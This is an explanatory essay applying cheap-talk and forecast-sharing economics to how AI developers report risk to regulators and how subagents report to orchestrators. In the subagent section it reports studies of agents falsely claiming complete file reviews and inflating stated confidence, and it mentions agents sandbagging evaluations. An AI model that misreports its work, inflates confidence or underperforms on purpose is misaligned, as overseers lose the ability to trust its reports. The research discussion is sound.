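# Eliciting truthful reports of AI capability and risk from those who gain by distorting them

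## Who reports, who decides, and why reports get distorted

Truthful elicitation is the problem of getting accurate information from a party who may gain by distorting it. It belongs to information economics and to mechanism design, the study of how to write rules under which self-interested parties produce the result the designer wants. Since about 2000, operations researchers have studied a narrower form of the problem, in which companies exaggerate their sales forecasts so that their suppliers build more capacity. In two newer forms, regulators depend on AI developers to tell them how capable and dangerous a model is, and AI systems that delegate work to other AI systems depend on those systems to report how the work went. In each case, a *reporter* holds the information and a *receiver* acts on the report.

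### A buyer, a supplier and a forecast

Lariviere and Cachon (2001), in *Contracting to Assure Supply*, studied a manufacturer that buys a critical component from a single supplier. The manufacturer gives a first forecast and offers a contract, the supplier builds capacity, and the manufacturer then gets better information and places its final order. Nobody knows the demand when the supplier builds, but the manufacturer has the best idea of it. Because the manufacturer loses little if the plant stands idle, it has a reason to inflate the forecast. The supplier knows this and may not believe even an honest forecast.

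Cisco, which makes the equipment that directs internet traffic, became the standard example of what inflated demand can cost. Relying on its demand forecasts, Cisco had stocked up on parts with long delivery times and committed itself to buying more. In April 2001, after a year in which demand had "consistently exceeded our expectations", it expected to take a charge of about $2.5 billion for excess inventory. Its annual report for 2001 records a charge of $2.25 billion, which the company then cut by $187 million, to about $2.06 billion, mainly because it settled its purchase commitments for less than it had expected.

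Cisco blamed its wrong forecasts on a sudden fall in demand, which its chief executive, John Chambers, compared to something worse than a 100-year flood. But a former manager, Ian Bell, told the Los Angeles Times in *Cisco's Slump Kills Off Some High-Tech Myths* (2001) that products were scarce and some customers ordered two or three times what they needed so that it would arrive on time. If a customer can cancel an order for free, a duplicate costs nothing and may shorten the wait, but a manufacturer that counts every order will overestimate demand. Bell left Cisco in 1999, before the worst of the boom, so his account is evidence of a habit among customers rather than of what they ordered in 2000. The case illustrates how duplicate orders can distort a forecast, but the downturn was also real, and it is unclear how much of the $2.06 billion resulted from duplicates.

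### Bias and private information in numbers

The forecast can get distorted even when both companies behave sensibly. Suppose a unit of capacity costs the supplier $4 to build and brings in $10 if the buyer uses it. Another unit is worth building if the chance that the buyer will need it is above 40%. If demand is equally likely to fall anywhere between 100 and 200 units, the supplier should build 160. The buyer earns $15 on every unit it sells and pays nothing for idle capacity, so it wants 200, enough to meet any possible demand. This 40-unit gap is the buyer's *bias*, the difference between the action the reporter wants and the action the receiver would take if it knew everything the reporter knows.

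Now suppose the market is equally likely to be ordinary (100 to 200 units) or strong (200 to 300), and only the buyer knows which. That knowledge is the buyer's *private information*, which economists also call its type. A supplier that always believes the buyer's report will build 160 units for an ordinary market and 260 for a strong one. If the buyer claims a strong market when the market is ordinary, its expected sales rise from 142 units to 150, which is worth $120 to it, while the supplier's expected profit falls from $780 to $460.

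A supplier that expects this will ignore the report and build 220 units, the quantity suited to the mixture of the two markets. This hurts honest buyers too. When the market is strong, 220 units is 40 too few, and compared with a forecast that the supplier could trust, the buyer loses $360 of expected profit and the supplier loses $80. These losses occur even if no buyer lies, because the supplier knows that a buyer could profit from lying.

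Economists call a rule *incentive compatible* if each reporter does best by telling the truth. The rule "build whatever the forecast implies" is not incentive compatible here, because the buyer in the ordinary market gains $120 by misreporting. Most mechanisms in this field are attempts to replace that rule with an incentive-compatible one.

### Talk, commitment and evidence

What a receiver can learn depends a good deal on the kind of report it gets. A forecast that costs nothing to make, binds nobody and cannot be checked is *cheap talk*. It can still carry some information, but the size of the reporter's bias limits how much. A *commitment* leaves the reporter worse off in some outcomes if it has exaggerated. For example, a buyer in the ordinary market would hesitate to place a non-refundable order for 250 units. *Verifiable evidence* is something the reporter can withhold but cannot fake,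 such as contracts the buyer's customers have already signed.

Chip manufacturing offers examples of all three. In January, TSMC (2026), the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, was planning to invest $52–56 billion in a year. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real. He had spent months asking TSMC's customers about it, and then the cloud companies that buy from them. The cloud companies told him that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck, but their assurances alone should have carried little weight, since cloud companies short of chips also gain when TSMC builds more. Wei also asked for evidence that AI was improving their business and looked at their finances, which are harder to embellish. Memory makers have gone further in securing commitments from buyers. According to Han (2026), in *Memory giants lock in up to 70%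 of capacity under long-term deals*, AI companies and cloud providers are increasingly signing supply agreements of three to five years. How much such an agreement reveals about demand depends on what the buyer owes if it walks away.

### A developer reporting to a regulator

A government starts out knowing less about what a new AI model can do than the company that trained it. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sets out what developers could pass on: the results of safety evaluations, evidence of dangerous capabilities, incidents that caused harm, and near misses. The gap is widest for models that a company uses only internally, which may be more capable than any publicly released model, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026)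 lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice as rules that now require confidential reports on internal use, but regulators still rely on the companies to fill in those reports.

A developer gains time and freedom from a reassuring report, because a finding of serious danger may delay a release or require expensive safeguards. *Internal Deployment Gaps* describes strong competitive pressure to deploy fast, because the first company to automate its own research gains an advantage that compounds. Reporting an incident can also expose a developer to liability and damage its reputation. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) thought that without legal protection, developers and others "may have strong reasons to suppress information" about risks. So a developer's risk estimates for a regulator are likely to be too low, and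 its incident reporting is likely to be distorted by leaving incidents out.

Customers and investors pay for capability, which gives companies the opposite incentive, to overstate it. The same skill can be both a selling point and a hazard, since a model that finds software flaws for a client can also find them for an attacker. This should limit the distortion somewhat, because a company cannot easily advertise a skill and then deny it to a regulator who reads the advertisement. The limit is weaker for internal models, which nobody advertises, and for probabilities of harm, which do not appear in sales material.

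Even a warning about danger may serve as advertising. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and restricted access to it. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing", a remark that Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, takes as the starting point for a model of the opposite temptation. There, a laboratory has verified a danger and can warn the people who would defend against it, but the warning also hints to a rival that the laboratory is ahead, and the rival may speed up. The laboratory gives the warning only if

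k ≤ b − Kx,

where k is the cost of preparing the report, b is what the laboratory gains from reporting (a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, plus any reward), K is its loss if the rival accelerates, and x is how much likelier the warning makes that. A laboratory with a valuable lead has a larger K, so it keeps quiet more often. This is a result about a model, and it assumes that the rival still has a chance of catching up. Ding also says that public records cannot establish whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

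These incentives make it harder for a regulator to correct for bias than it is for a supplier. A supplier knows that forecasts tend to be too high and can adjust them down. But a developer may play down a risk in one document and play up a related capability in another, so a regulator cannot apply one standard correction to everything the company says. Developers also suffer from accidents, though they bear only part of the harm, so the bias is smaller than a pure conflict of interest would produce.

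### A subagent reporting to an orchestrator

Many AI products now use an *orchestrator* that splits up a task and *subagents* that do the parts and report back. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that economists' models of delegation fit this arrangement. A subagent has read material that the orchestrator has not, and the orchestrator may never see the subagent's reasoning. The paper separates hidden information (what the subagent knows, such as how likely its answer is to be right) from hidden action (what it did, such as whether it ran the tests).

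It is less obvious what a subagent gains by exaggerating, as nobody pays it. It may gain influence through selection, if the orchestrator uses only the answers with the highest stated confidence. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*. They held each agent's answer, evidence and initial confidence fixed, then asked the same language model to state its confidence again under different payoffs. When the payoff depended on selection alone, stated confidence was 0.218 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than under a neutral request. Ordinary overconfidence cannot explain the increase, since the answer and the evidence had not changed. But the researchers told the agents the payoff explicitly, which an ordinary orchestrator does not do, so the experiment shows that agents will respond to such an incentive but not how often they meet one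 in practice.

Training may also distort reports. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models long but feasible file reviews, with no pressure to deceive and no stated reward, and compared the final reports with records of which files the agents had opened. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. Of those incomplete runs, 80.4% ended in a misleading report: 52.8% claimed a full review outright, and the rest did not mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that training may reward work that looks finished without checking whether it is, in which case an honest admission would have scored worse than a false claim. The agents in the main experiment reported to a user, but they would presumably do the same when reporting to an orchestrator, because they face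 the same choice about what to disclose.

In both experiments the distortion is upward, as with a buyer's forecast, but it can also be downward. Rauba and colleagues mention agents that *sandbag*, or deliberately perform below their ability on a test, to gain access to some resource.

### How far the comparison holds

The parts of the three problems correspond roughly as follows. This is an inference from the problems' structure, since Lariviere and Cachon wrote about components, not AI.

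| Supply chain | Developer and regulator | Subagent and orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | AI developer | Subagent |
| Supplier | Regulator | Orchestrator |
| Demand forecast | Reported capabilities, incidents and risk estimates | Stated confidence or claim of completion |
| Capacity | Safeguards and limits on release | Reliance on the work, or further checking |
| Realised demand | Harm that does or does not occur | Whether the work proves correct and complete |
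| Forecast too high | Danger too low; capability too high when customers are listening | Confidence and completion too high |

The comparison is weakest in the row for realised demand. A supplier finds out within months what the buyer really needed and can compare the forecast with it. A catastrophe may never happen, and its absence is very weak evidence of whether a developer's estimate was honest. Suppose a developer puts the chance of a catastrophe from its model at 1 in 1,000 a year when the true figure is 1 in 100. Ten years without one have a probability of 99% on the developer's figure and 90% on the true one. Such a record favours the developer's wrong figure, though it would take about 330 years without a catastrophe to favour it by twenty to one.

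The receiver's own action also makes it harder to check a report against what happened. If a regulator demands strong safeguards and nothing goes wrong, the model may have been harmless or the safeguards may have worked. Suppliers have a milder version of this problem, since one that builds 160 units and sells them all may never learn whether the buyer could have sold 190. Searching for danger before release only partly solves the problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that when a team probes a model for weaknesses, finding no risks does not imply that the risks are low, particularly if the team had limited access or resources.

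Other AI reports are easier to score. A claim that a model cannot do some task can be tested, and an incident usually leaves traces that an inspector could find. A subagent's claim to have read every file is even easier to score, because an orchestrator with access to the log can check it within seconds.

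## What can be learned from reports that cost nothing to make

A risk estimate that nobody can check is cheap talk, but a regulator can still learn something from it if the developer wants nearly the same thing. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much information such reports can convey when the two sides' interests differ.

### A developer, a regulator and one number

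In Crawford and Sobel's model, the reporter observes a number (the state) and sends a message, and the receiver then chooses an action. The message affects the two sides only through the action it leads to, and both know how large the bias is.

Let the state be the risk θ from an AI model, on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose the regulator starts out thinking every value equally likely. The action is a, the strictness of the safeguards, on the same scale. The regulator wants strictness to equal the risk, and the developer wants it 0.1 lower. Each side loses the square of the distance from its ideal:

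regulator's loss = (a − θ)²

developer's loss = (a − (θ − 0.1))²

Under these formulas, safeguards that are laxer than the developer wants hurt it as much as safeguards that are stricter than it wants by the same amount.

Exact reports cannot work here. If the regulator believed each number, a developer with a risk of 0.6 would report 0.5 and get the strictness it wants. A regulator that expected this would add 0.1 to every report, so the developer would report 0.4, and each further correction would lead to a larger distortion.

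Now suppose the developer says only whether the risk is below or above 0.7. The regulator sets strictness at the middle of the reported range, which is 0.35 for "below" and 0.85 for "above". The developer can no longer slightly understate its risk, because the only lie available moves strictness by 0.5. If its risk is 0.8, it wants a strictness of 0.7, which is closer to 0.85 than to 0.35, so it truthfully says "above". If its risk is 0.6, it wants 0.5 and truthfully says "below". At exactly 0.7 it wants 0.6, which is 0.25 away from both, so it is indifferent. This is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour alone.

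The line has to be at 0.7. If it were at 0.5, the regulator would set 0.25 or 0.75, and a developer with a risk of 0.55, who wants 0.45, would do better by claiming to be below the line. For a line at t, the developer at the line must want a strictness halfway between the two on offer:

t − 0.1 = ½ [t/2 + (1 + t)/2], which gives t = 0.7.

A third message is not possible here. By the same calculation, the range below any dividing line must be wider than the range above it by four times the bias, or 0.4 here. Three ranges would have to be w, w + 0.4 and w + 0.8 wide, which adds up to more than 1.2, but the scale is only 1 long. In general, N messages are possible with a bias of b only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1.

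Two messages are possible only if the bias b is below 0.25. The line between them is at 0.5 + 2b, so it rises with the bias and reaches 1 when b is 0.25, which leaves no developers above it. Without any information, the regulator would set strictness at 0.5. At a bias of 0.25, a developer with the highest possible risk would want 0.75 and would be indifferent between 0.5 and 1. Every developer with a lower risk would prefer being treated as average to admitting the maximum risk.

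| Bias | Most messages that can survive | Regulator's typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (nothing conveyed) | 0.29 |

The developer may submit a long document estimating the risk at 0.43 rather than simply saying "below 0.7", but in this equilibrium the regulator should conclude only that the risk is below 0.7. The reassuring message reveals less than the alarming one because it covers a range of 0.7 rather than 0.3. The ranges differ because a developer admits to high risk only when the risk is high enough that lax rules would hurt the developer too.

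The developer also does worse because it lacks credibility. Before it knows the risk, its expected loss is 0.010 if it will always be honest and believed, 0.041 with two messages and 0.093 with none. It would like to promise complete honesty in advance, but it has no way to make the promise binding. Crawford and Sobel show, under some further assumptions, that before the risk is known both sides expect to do best in the equilibrium with the most messages, and that the receiver learns more as their interests converge. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist and repaired it, so the theorem stands.) But nothing guarantees that the two sides will reach the best equilibrium. If the regulator ignores every report, the developer has no reason to make its reports informative, and the regulator is then right to ignore them.

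### Why a forecast conveys nothing

Reports are less informative in the supply chain model that Özer, Zheng and Chen (2011) studied in *Trust in Forecast Information Sharing*. In the model, a supplier asks a manufacturer for its private forecast before building capacity. They proved that in the only equilibrium, the manufacturer's report does not depend on its forecast and the supplier ignores it.

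The earlier example of the buyer in an ordinary or a strong market illustrates the proof. Suppose one report leads the supplier to build 160 units and another leads it to build 260. The buyer gains by sending the second report in either market, by $120 in the ordinary one and $1,230 in the strong one. The buyer therefore always sends that report, so it reveals nothing about the market, and the supplier goes back to building 220 units. The same argument applies to any two different capacities that reports might lead to, so no report can change how much the supplier builds.

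The buyer's forecast fails because the buyer loses nothing when the supplier builds too much, so no buyer ever has a reason to ask for less. The cause is not that the buyer's bias is larger than the developer's. Suppose the buyer still wanted 40 units more than the supplier would build in either market, but idle capacity hurt it as much as a shortage did. In the ordinary market it would want 200 units, and 160 would be closer to that than 260, so it would tell the truth. The report would be completely honest even though the bias was still 40 units.

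### Does a developer ever want stricter rules?

A developer's risk estimate resembles either the forecast or the coarse message, depending on whether a developer with a dangerous model would itself be worse off under lax rules. None of these economists wrote about AI, so what follows is an inference from their models.

The coarse message can be credible because the developer bears part of an accident's harm, but in a simple variant of the example that part has to be large. Suppose a strictness of a costs the developer a²/2 and prevents harm worth θa. A regulator that counts all of the harm and all of the cost wants a = θ. A developer that bears a share s of the harm wants only a = sθ, so its bias grows with the risk θ. At the dividing line t, the developer's preferred strictness, st, must again be halfway between the two strictness levels. This gives t = 1/(4s − 2), which is below 1 only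 if s is greater than three quarters. A developer that bears three quarters of the harm or less therefore cannot send any credible message. The three-quarters figure depends on the assumed cost and on the uniform risk, but for a catastrophe that would hurt millions of people, a company whose losses stop at its own bankruptcy probably bears a share far below any such threshold.

Even a developer that bears all of the harm may have no reason to report risk truthfully, because regulation usually sets only a minimum. A developer that privately learns its model is dangerous can add whatever safeguards it likes without telling anyone, so a lax rule does it no harm, just as idle capacity costs the buyer nothing. It therefore prefers the laxest rule at every level of risk, and its estimate is as uninformative as the buyer's forecast.

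The coarse message better describes cases where the developer needs something it cannot provide for itself. It may want the government to help protect the model from theft or to impose the same safeguards on its rivals, or it may need software companies to patch the flaws its model has found. A developer with a dangerous model then loses if the regulator believes the model is safe. So a regulator should expect to learn more from a developer's unverified estimate if a high estimate also brings help, and very little if it brings only restrictions on that developer.

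### One statement heard by two audiences

Developers also talk to investors, who reward capability. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) asked when a second listener makes a reporter more honest. In their model, the reporter knows which of two states holds, and each listener chooses between two actions and wants the one that fits the state. The reporter's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from the two listeners' actions. A public statement can be honest if, in each state, the reporter does at least as well by telling both listeners the truth as by lying to both.

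One of Farrell and Gibbons's examples is a company that wants a bond-rating agency to think its profits are high and a union to think they are low. Neither can believe what the company tells it in private. In public, overstating profits would help the company with the agency but hurt it with the union, and understating them would do the reverse, so the company may be credible to both. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

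As an example, these invented numbers show what a developer with either a strong or a weak model would gain by telling the truth instead of lying.

| Audience | Model is strong | Model is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Investors alone | +5 | −2 |
| Regulator alone | −3 | +3 |
| Both at once | +2 | +1 |

In private, a developer would tell investors that a weak model is strong and tell the regulator that a strong model is weak. If both hear the same public report, the developer does better by telling the truth in either case. This works only because investment is worth more to the developer when the model is strong (5) than when it is weak (2). If investment were worth 5 either way, a developer with a weak model would lose 5 with investors by telling the truth and gain only 3 with the regulator. It would then claim that its model was strong whether or not it was, and nobody would learn anything from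 the report. Opposite incentives are therefore not enough to make a public report honest unless which one is larger depends on the model's strength.

Both audiences must also care about the same fact. A developer can announce that its model is extremely capable and extremely safe, which pleases both investors and regulators, so speaking in public does little to stop it from understating the risk.

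A second listener can also prevent communication that would have worked in private, which Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. In their example, a company could speak credibly to its investors alone, but a rival that is thinking of entering the market is also listening. If the company cares more about keeping the rival out than about raising money, neither listener learns anything from its public statements. Similarly, a developer that would privately ask a regulator for help with a dangerous model might not do so in front of a competitor.

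In Ding's related model of safety warnings, a laboratory holds verified evidence, which it can withhold but not lie about. In the numerical example, 18% of the advanced laboratories that find a danger disclose it when every warning is public. Adding a confidential channel to defenders raises this share to 31%, and the chance that a public warning makes the rival speed up falls from 61% to 8%. Ding chose the parameters for illustration, so the direction of the effect matters more than its size.

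This complicates the case for giving different audiences different information. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* favoured tiered disclosure, which gives trusted technical bodies details withheld from the public, mainly to keep dangerous information from people who would misuse it. Confidential reporting lets a developer be candid without informing rivals, but it also removes the restraint that comes from investors seeing the report. A regulator could keep some of that restraint by comparing the confidential report with what the company has told its investors about the same skills.

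In Farrell and Gibbons's model, a reporter that would be honest with each of two listeners in private would also be honest with both in public. That result does not hold generally, because McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, gave the reporter three possible types instead of two and found cases where private statements convey information but no public statement is credible.

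The developer may also prefer to say nothing. Suppose that, without any statement, investors assume the model is strong and the regulator assumes it is weak. With the payoffs in the table, a developer with a strong model then gets 5 from silence and 2 from an honest public statement, while a developer with a weak model gets 3 from silence and 1 from an honest public statement. Farrell and Gibbons found the same temptation for a boss with one promotion to give and two candidates, who may keep both by telling neither who will get it. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, found that most acknowledge no such risks publicly, so outsiders cannot tell a company that manages its risks quietly from one that does not manage them at all. But this silence may have a simpler cause than a wish to please two audiences, since the same study suggests that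 companies get little credit for disclosing risks and may attract criticism.

### Where the assumptions fail for AI

Crawford and Sobel's model assumes that the developer reports once, through a reliable channel, to a regulator that knows the developer's bias and can never check the report. It also assumes that the developer has no objection to lying. Several of these assumptions are false for AI developers, and dropping them does not always help the regulator.

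Developers report again with each new model, so a false claim today can damage their credibility later, but only if someone eventually discovers that it was false. An evaluator can test a statement about what a model can do, and the statement is then no longer cheap talk. But repeated reporting gives a developer little reason to be careful when stating a probability of catastrophe.

More elaborate communication can help even when nobody checks the reports. *Cheap Talk* (Krishna and Morgan, 2018) lists it as one of three remedies for biased advice, along with asking more experts and writing contracts. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) finds that an unreliable channel can convey more information than a reliable one, an idea it traces to Roger Myerson's example of a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time.

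A similar method works in the regulator's example with a bias of 0.25, where direct talk conveys nothing. Suppose developers with a risk below 0.75 send a reassurance, the others send nothing, and a third of all reassurances get lost. When a reassurance arrives, the regulator sets strictness at 0.375. When none arrives, it sets strictness at only 0.625, because it cannot tell a high risk from a lost message. A developer with a risk of 0.75 wants 0.5, halfway between the two, and developers with a higher risk prefer to stay silent. They can tolerate the regulator's response to silence because some lower-risk developers' reassurances get lost. The regulator's average squared error falls from 0.083 to 0.068. This modest gain disappears if developers always want the laxest rule, because then all of them would send the reassurance.

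Regulators are also unsure how biased a particular developer is. Blume and colleagues describe a model by John Morgan and Phillip Stocken in which the reporter may be biased upward or may share the receiver's interests exactly. An unbiased reporter can then reveal low values precisely, since a biased one would not want to claim them. If the possible bias is downward, as with risk, the result should reverse, and an unbiased developer could reveal high risks precisely but not low ones. However, if developers can gain from sounding dangerous, for example because a warning also works as advertising, reports of high risk become harder to believe too.

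The most doubtful assumption is that people lie whenever they gain by it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik 2009) studies reporters who can lie but face consequences for it, such as guilt or the risk of a penalty. Blume and colleagues report a result by Kartik and two co-authors that such consequences can make reports fully revealing if the quantity being reported has no upper limit. Reporters still exaggerate, but by amounts that the receiver can work out and subtract. This result does not carry over directly to a developer's risk estimate, because a bounded scale, such as a probability, does not always leave room to exaggerate further. But some aversion to lying would explain why participants in Özer, Zheng and Chen's experiments cooperated where their proof predicts that nobody will.

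## Trust and reputation: evidence from forecast-sharing experiments

In laboratory experiments, people exaggerate their forecasts less than they could, and recipients partly believe those forecasts. Özer, Zheng and Chen found this when they tested their own theoretical result that an unverifiable forecast should convey no information.

### Forecasts between strangers

Participants played either a manufacturer or a supplier. In each round, the manufacturer learned a private forecast, which was equally likely to be any number from 100 to 400, and sent the supplier a message about it. The supplier then decided how much capacity to build. Demand was the forecast plus a random error that neither side could foresee, and the manufacturer bought what it needed, up to the supplier's capacity.

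The four treatments combined a high or low capacity cost with high or low market uncertainty. In the treatment where both were high, a unit of capacity cost the supplier 60 experimental dollars. The manufacturer paid 75 for each unit it took and resold it for 100, and the forecast error ranged from −75 to +75 units. The supplier gained 15 on each unit sold and lost 60 on each idle unit, so it had to be 80% sure of selling a unit before building it. A supplier that knew the forecast would do best to build 45 units fewer. The manufacturer paid nothing for idle capacity and wanted 75 units more than the forecast, so the bias was 120 units.

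The sessions lasted 100 rounds. In each round, participants got a new anonymous partner and a random role, so nobody could profit from a reputation for honesty. If everyone had behaved as the proof predicts, suppliers in this treatment would have ignored the messages and built about 159 units every round. But in all four treatments, manufacturers with higher forecasts sent higher messages, and suppliers that received higher messages built more.

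In the original experiment, only eight people played the treatment with high cost and high uncertainty, where the effect was weakest. Leider, Keppler and colleagues repeated that treatment with 46 people at Cornell and 44 at Michigan in *Replication Report for "Trust in Forecast Information Sharing"*. Covid-19 restrictions made three-hour sessions impractical, so they ran 30 rounds instead of 100. For each extra unit in the forecast, the message rose by 0.72 units at Cornell and 0.75 at Michigan. For each extra unit in the message, capacity rose by 0.61 units at Cornell and 0.59 at Michigan. Over the first 30 rounds of the original experiment, the corresponding increases were 0.64 for the message and 0.66 for capacity. They also found no significant trend over the original 100 rounds, which makes it unlikely that participants were honest only until they understood the game.

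The two slopes multiply to about 0.44, so an extra 100 units in the forecast led to about 44 more units of capacity. A fully informed supplier would have built 100 more. The lines that the researchers fitted to the Cornell data imply these averages:

| Private forecast | Message | Capacity built | Best capacity for a supplier that knows the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 180 | 156 | 55 |
| 250 | 287 | 222 | 205 |
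| 400 | 395 | 287 | 355 |

Manufacturers exaggerated most when their forecasts were low, perhaps because a forecast near 400 leaves little room to exaggerate. Their exaggeration hurt manufacturers with high forecasts. A manufacturer with a forecast of 400 reported it almost exactly and still got 68 units too few. At a forecast of 100, a supplier that built 156 units could expect to lose about 1,960 experimental dollars, when it could have earned 600 by building 55.

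The messages only partly revealed the forecasts, because manufacturers exaggerated by different amounts. If every manufacturer had reported exactly 108 plus 0.72 times its forecast, a supplier who knew the formula could have worked out each forecast perfectly, so the slopes do not directly measure how much information got through. The standard errors in the replication imply that forecasts account for only about half of the variation in messages. A supplier who knew how manufacturers exaggerate on average could have cut its typical error about the forecast from 87 units to about 60.

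### Trust as a number

To explain their results, Özer, Zheng and Chen added two quantities to the standard model. One is the manufacturer's discomfort at lying, β, and the other is the supplier's trust, α, which runs from 0 to 1:

manufacturer's payoff = expected profit − β × |message − forecast|

supplier's estimate = α × message + (1 − α) × (a random forecast no higher than the message)

Suppose the message is 300. A supplier with full trust (α = 1) takes the forecast to be 300. One with no trust (α = 0) thinks it could be anything from 100 to 300, with an average of 200. At α = 0.5 the average estimate is 250.

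The manufacturer's equation explains why people exaggerate moderately. If suppliers add 0.6 units of capacity for each extra unit in the message, an extra unit of exaggeration earns the manufacturer up to 15 experimental dollars (0.6 × 25). Somebody with a β above 15 will therefore never exaggerate. Somebody with a β of 6 will exaggerate until the chance of needing the added capacity falls to 40%, where the expected gain from another unit is 6. With a β of zero, the manufacturer always claims the maximum, as in the standard theory.

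Özer, Zheng and Chen found that capacity cost affected cooperation more than market uncertainty did. The payoffs may explain why. If capacity cost 15 instead of 60, the supplier would lose only 15 on each idle unit, and the bias would shrink from 120 units to 30. Lower market uncertainty would also shrink the bias, but a supplier that believed a false forecast would still lose 60 on each idle unit. An honest manufacturer can also blame market uncertainty when its forecast turns out wrong.

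Participants may have failed to think far enough ahead, rather than being honest or trusting. A supplier may believe a message because it has not considered how much the manufacturer gains by lying, and a manufacturer may exaggerate too little because it underestimates how far the supplier will discount its message. Li, Özer and Subramanian compared this explanation with the trust model in *Are We Strategically Naïve or Guided by Trust and Trustworthiness*. They used data from a related experiment, in which a supplier tells a retailer how well a product will sell and always wants as much shelf space as possible. A supplier that expects bigger claims to win more space has no selfish reason to stop at a modest exaggeration, but may do so because it dislikes lying.

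Overall, trust explained honest talk better than people's failure to think ahead did. Li and colleagues point out that this matters for policy. If honest talk rests on trust, a receiver can improve communication by making itself less vulnerable to a false report, as well as through verification, contracts or punishment, which would be its only options if honesty rested on a failure to think ahead. The distinction also matters for AI companies, because they can hire lawyers and strategists to think several steps ahead.

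### Keeping score

Honesty should be easier to sustain when people meet again. Özer, Zheng and Chen also had the same pairs play together repeatedly, and these pairs cooperated more than strangers did.

*Information Sharing in a Long-Term Supply Chain Relationship* (Ren, Cohen and colleagues, 2010) models how a supplier could use a continuing relationship to make honest forecasting worthwhile for its customer. In each period, the customer forecasts either high or low demand. The supplier later sees the customer's order but never the true demand. It cannot simply stop trusting the customer after one wrong forecast, because honest forecasts are sometimes wrong and it would soon punish an honest customer.

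The supplier instead scores the customer over a review lasting many periods. A customer that forecasts high demand earns a point if it has not done so suspiciously often and its average order after high forecasts has been large enough. A customer that forecasts low demand earns a point if its average order after low forecasts has been small enough. If the score is too low at the end of the review, the supplier ignores the customer's forecasts and builds the same capacity for a fixed number of periods. Then a new review begins.

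Ren and colleagues proved that under this system the customer can do best by always telling the truth, and that the supplier then almost never has to punish it. For this to hold, the customer must care enough about future business, which depends on its patience and on how likely the relationship is to survive each period. Each review must also cover many forecasts. Suppose 30% of markets are strong but a customer claims that 45% are. After 20 forecasts it will have claimed nine strong markets instead of the expected six, but an honest customer would report at least nine about 11% of the time. After 100 forecasts it will have claimed 45 instead of 30, and an honest customer would report at least 45 in only about one review in 1,000.

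The supplier can do this arithmetic only because it knows how often strong markets occur and how large orders tend to be in each kind of market. The model also assumes that these facts never change and that each period's demand is independent of the last. In practice, companies such as Sun Microsystems have used quarterly scorecards, but to rate suppliers' performance rather than customers' honesty.

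### Orders for chip-making machines

Makers of chip-manufacturing equipment seem to remember how reliable a buyer's forecasts have been. A chipmaker sends them non-binding "soft orders" two years or more ahead, and usually makes an order firm only three to six months before delivery. To deliver on time, the supplier has to start work while the order is still soft. In *An Empirical Analysis of Forecast Sharing in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain*, Terwiesch, Ren and colleagues (2005) followed 3,031 orders from one very large chipmaker to 78 suppliers between September 1999 and July 2001. Only 53.2% of the soft orders became firm.

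Suppliers delivered later if the chipmaker had recently cancelled more of its orders with them. A cancellation rate one percentage point higher was associated with a wait about 1.6 days longer. The effect was much stronger when demand for equipment exceeded supply, because reserving capacity for an order that was later cancelled then meant turning away other customers. Delivery also took longer when the chipmaker had often changed its requested delivery dates, even though those changes may simply have reflected new information.

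The chipmaker retaliated in turn by cancelling more orders with suppliers that had delivered late. Terwiesch and colleagues say that one week of past lateness raised the chance of cancellation by 19 percentage points. That is probably too high, because they read a logit coefficient of 0.19 as a change in probability, when it measures a change in log odds. Near the average cancellation rate, a coefficient of 0.19 corresponds to an increase of about 5 percentage points.

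These data show that both sides responded to past behaviour, but not that the chipmaker lied. A company may cancel an honest order because its market has collapsed, and an outsider cannot tell this from the cancellation of a dishonest one. Two years of mutual punishment also did not produce anything close to the full trust in Ren and colleagues' model. Cohen, Ho and colleagues, in *Measuring Imputed Cost in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain*, estimated that a supplier treated a cancellation as about twice as costly as a delay, and holding unsold equipment as about three times as costly as a delay. The supplier therefore started work late, which undermined the purpose of sharing forecasts. The market was also unusual, with one dominant buyer, a single supplier for each machine and fast-changing technology, and Terwiesch and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply elsewhere.

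The chipmaker later replaced its single-number forecasts, which kept changing, with ranges such as five to ten machines a year. A range can remain accurate after new information that would make an exact forecast look like a broken promise. As in Crawford and Sobel's model, a vaguer message may be easier to believe.

### When honesty looks like incompetence

Concern for reputation can also make people less honest. An expert may care more about looking well informed than about what the listener does. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022) tested this in *Looking into Crystal Balls* with 94 participants, some as reporters and others as evaluators.

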